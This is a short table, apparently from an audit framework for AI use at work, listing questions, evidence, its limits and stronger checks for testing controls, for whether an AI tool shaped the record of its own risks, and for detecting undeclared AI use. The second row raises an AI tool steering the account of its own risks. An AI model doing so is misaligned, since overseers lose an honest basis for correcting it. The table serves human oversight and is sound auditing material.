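| Do the controls work? | Each control's owner, test dates and results | That the control catches errors like those in the tests | How it performs on other kinds of error | New kinds of inserted error, chosen by an outsider |
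| Did the tool shape the record of its own risks? | The AI contributions that people declared | That people challenged the tool's suggestions | Risks that the tool and the team both missed | List of causes that people write first, from logged errors |
| Did anyone use AI without declaring it? | Runs of the approved tool; signed statements | Undeclared use, if two lists are unusually alike | That nobody used another tool | Supervised analysis without internet access; anonymous staff survey |
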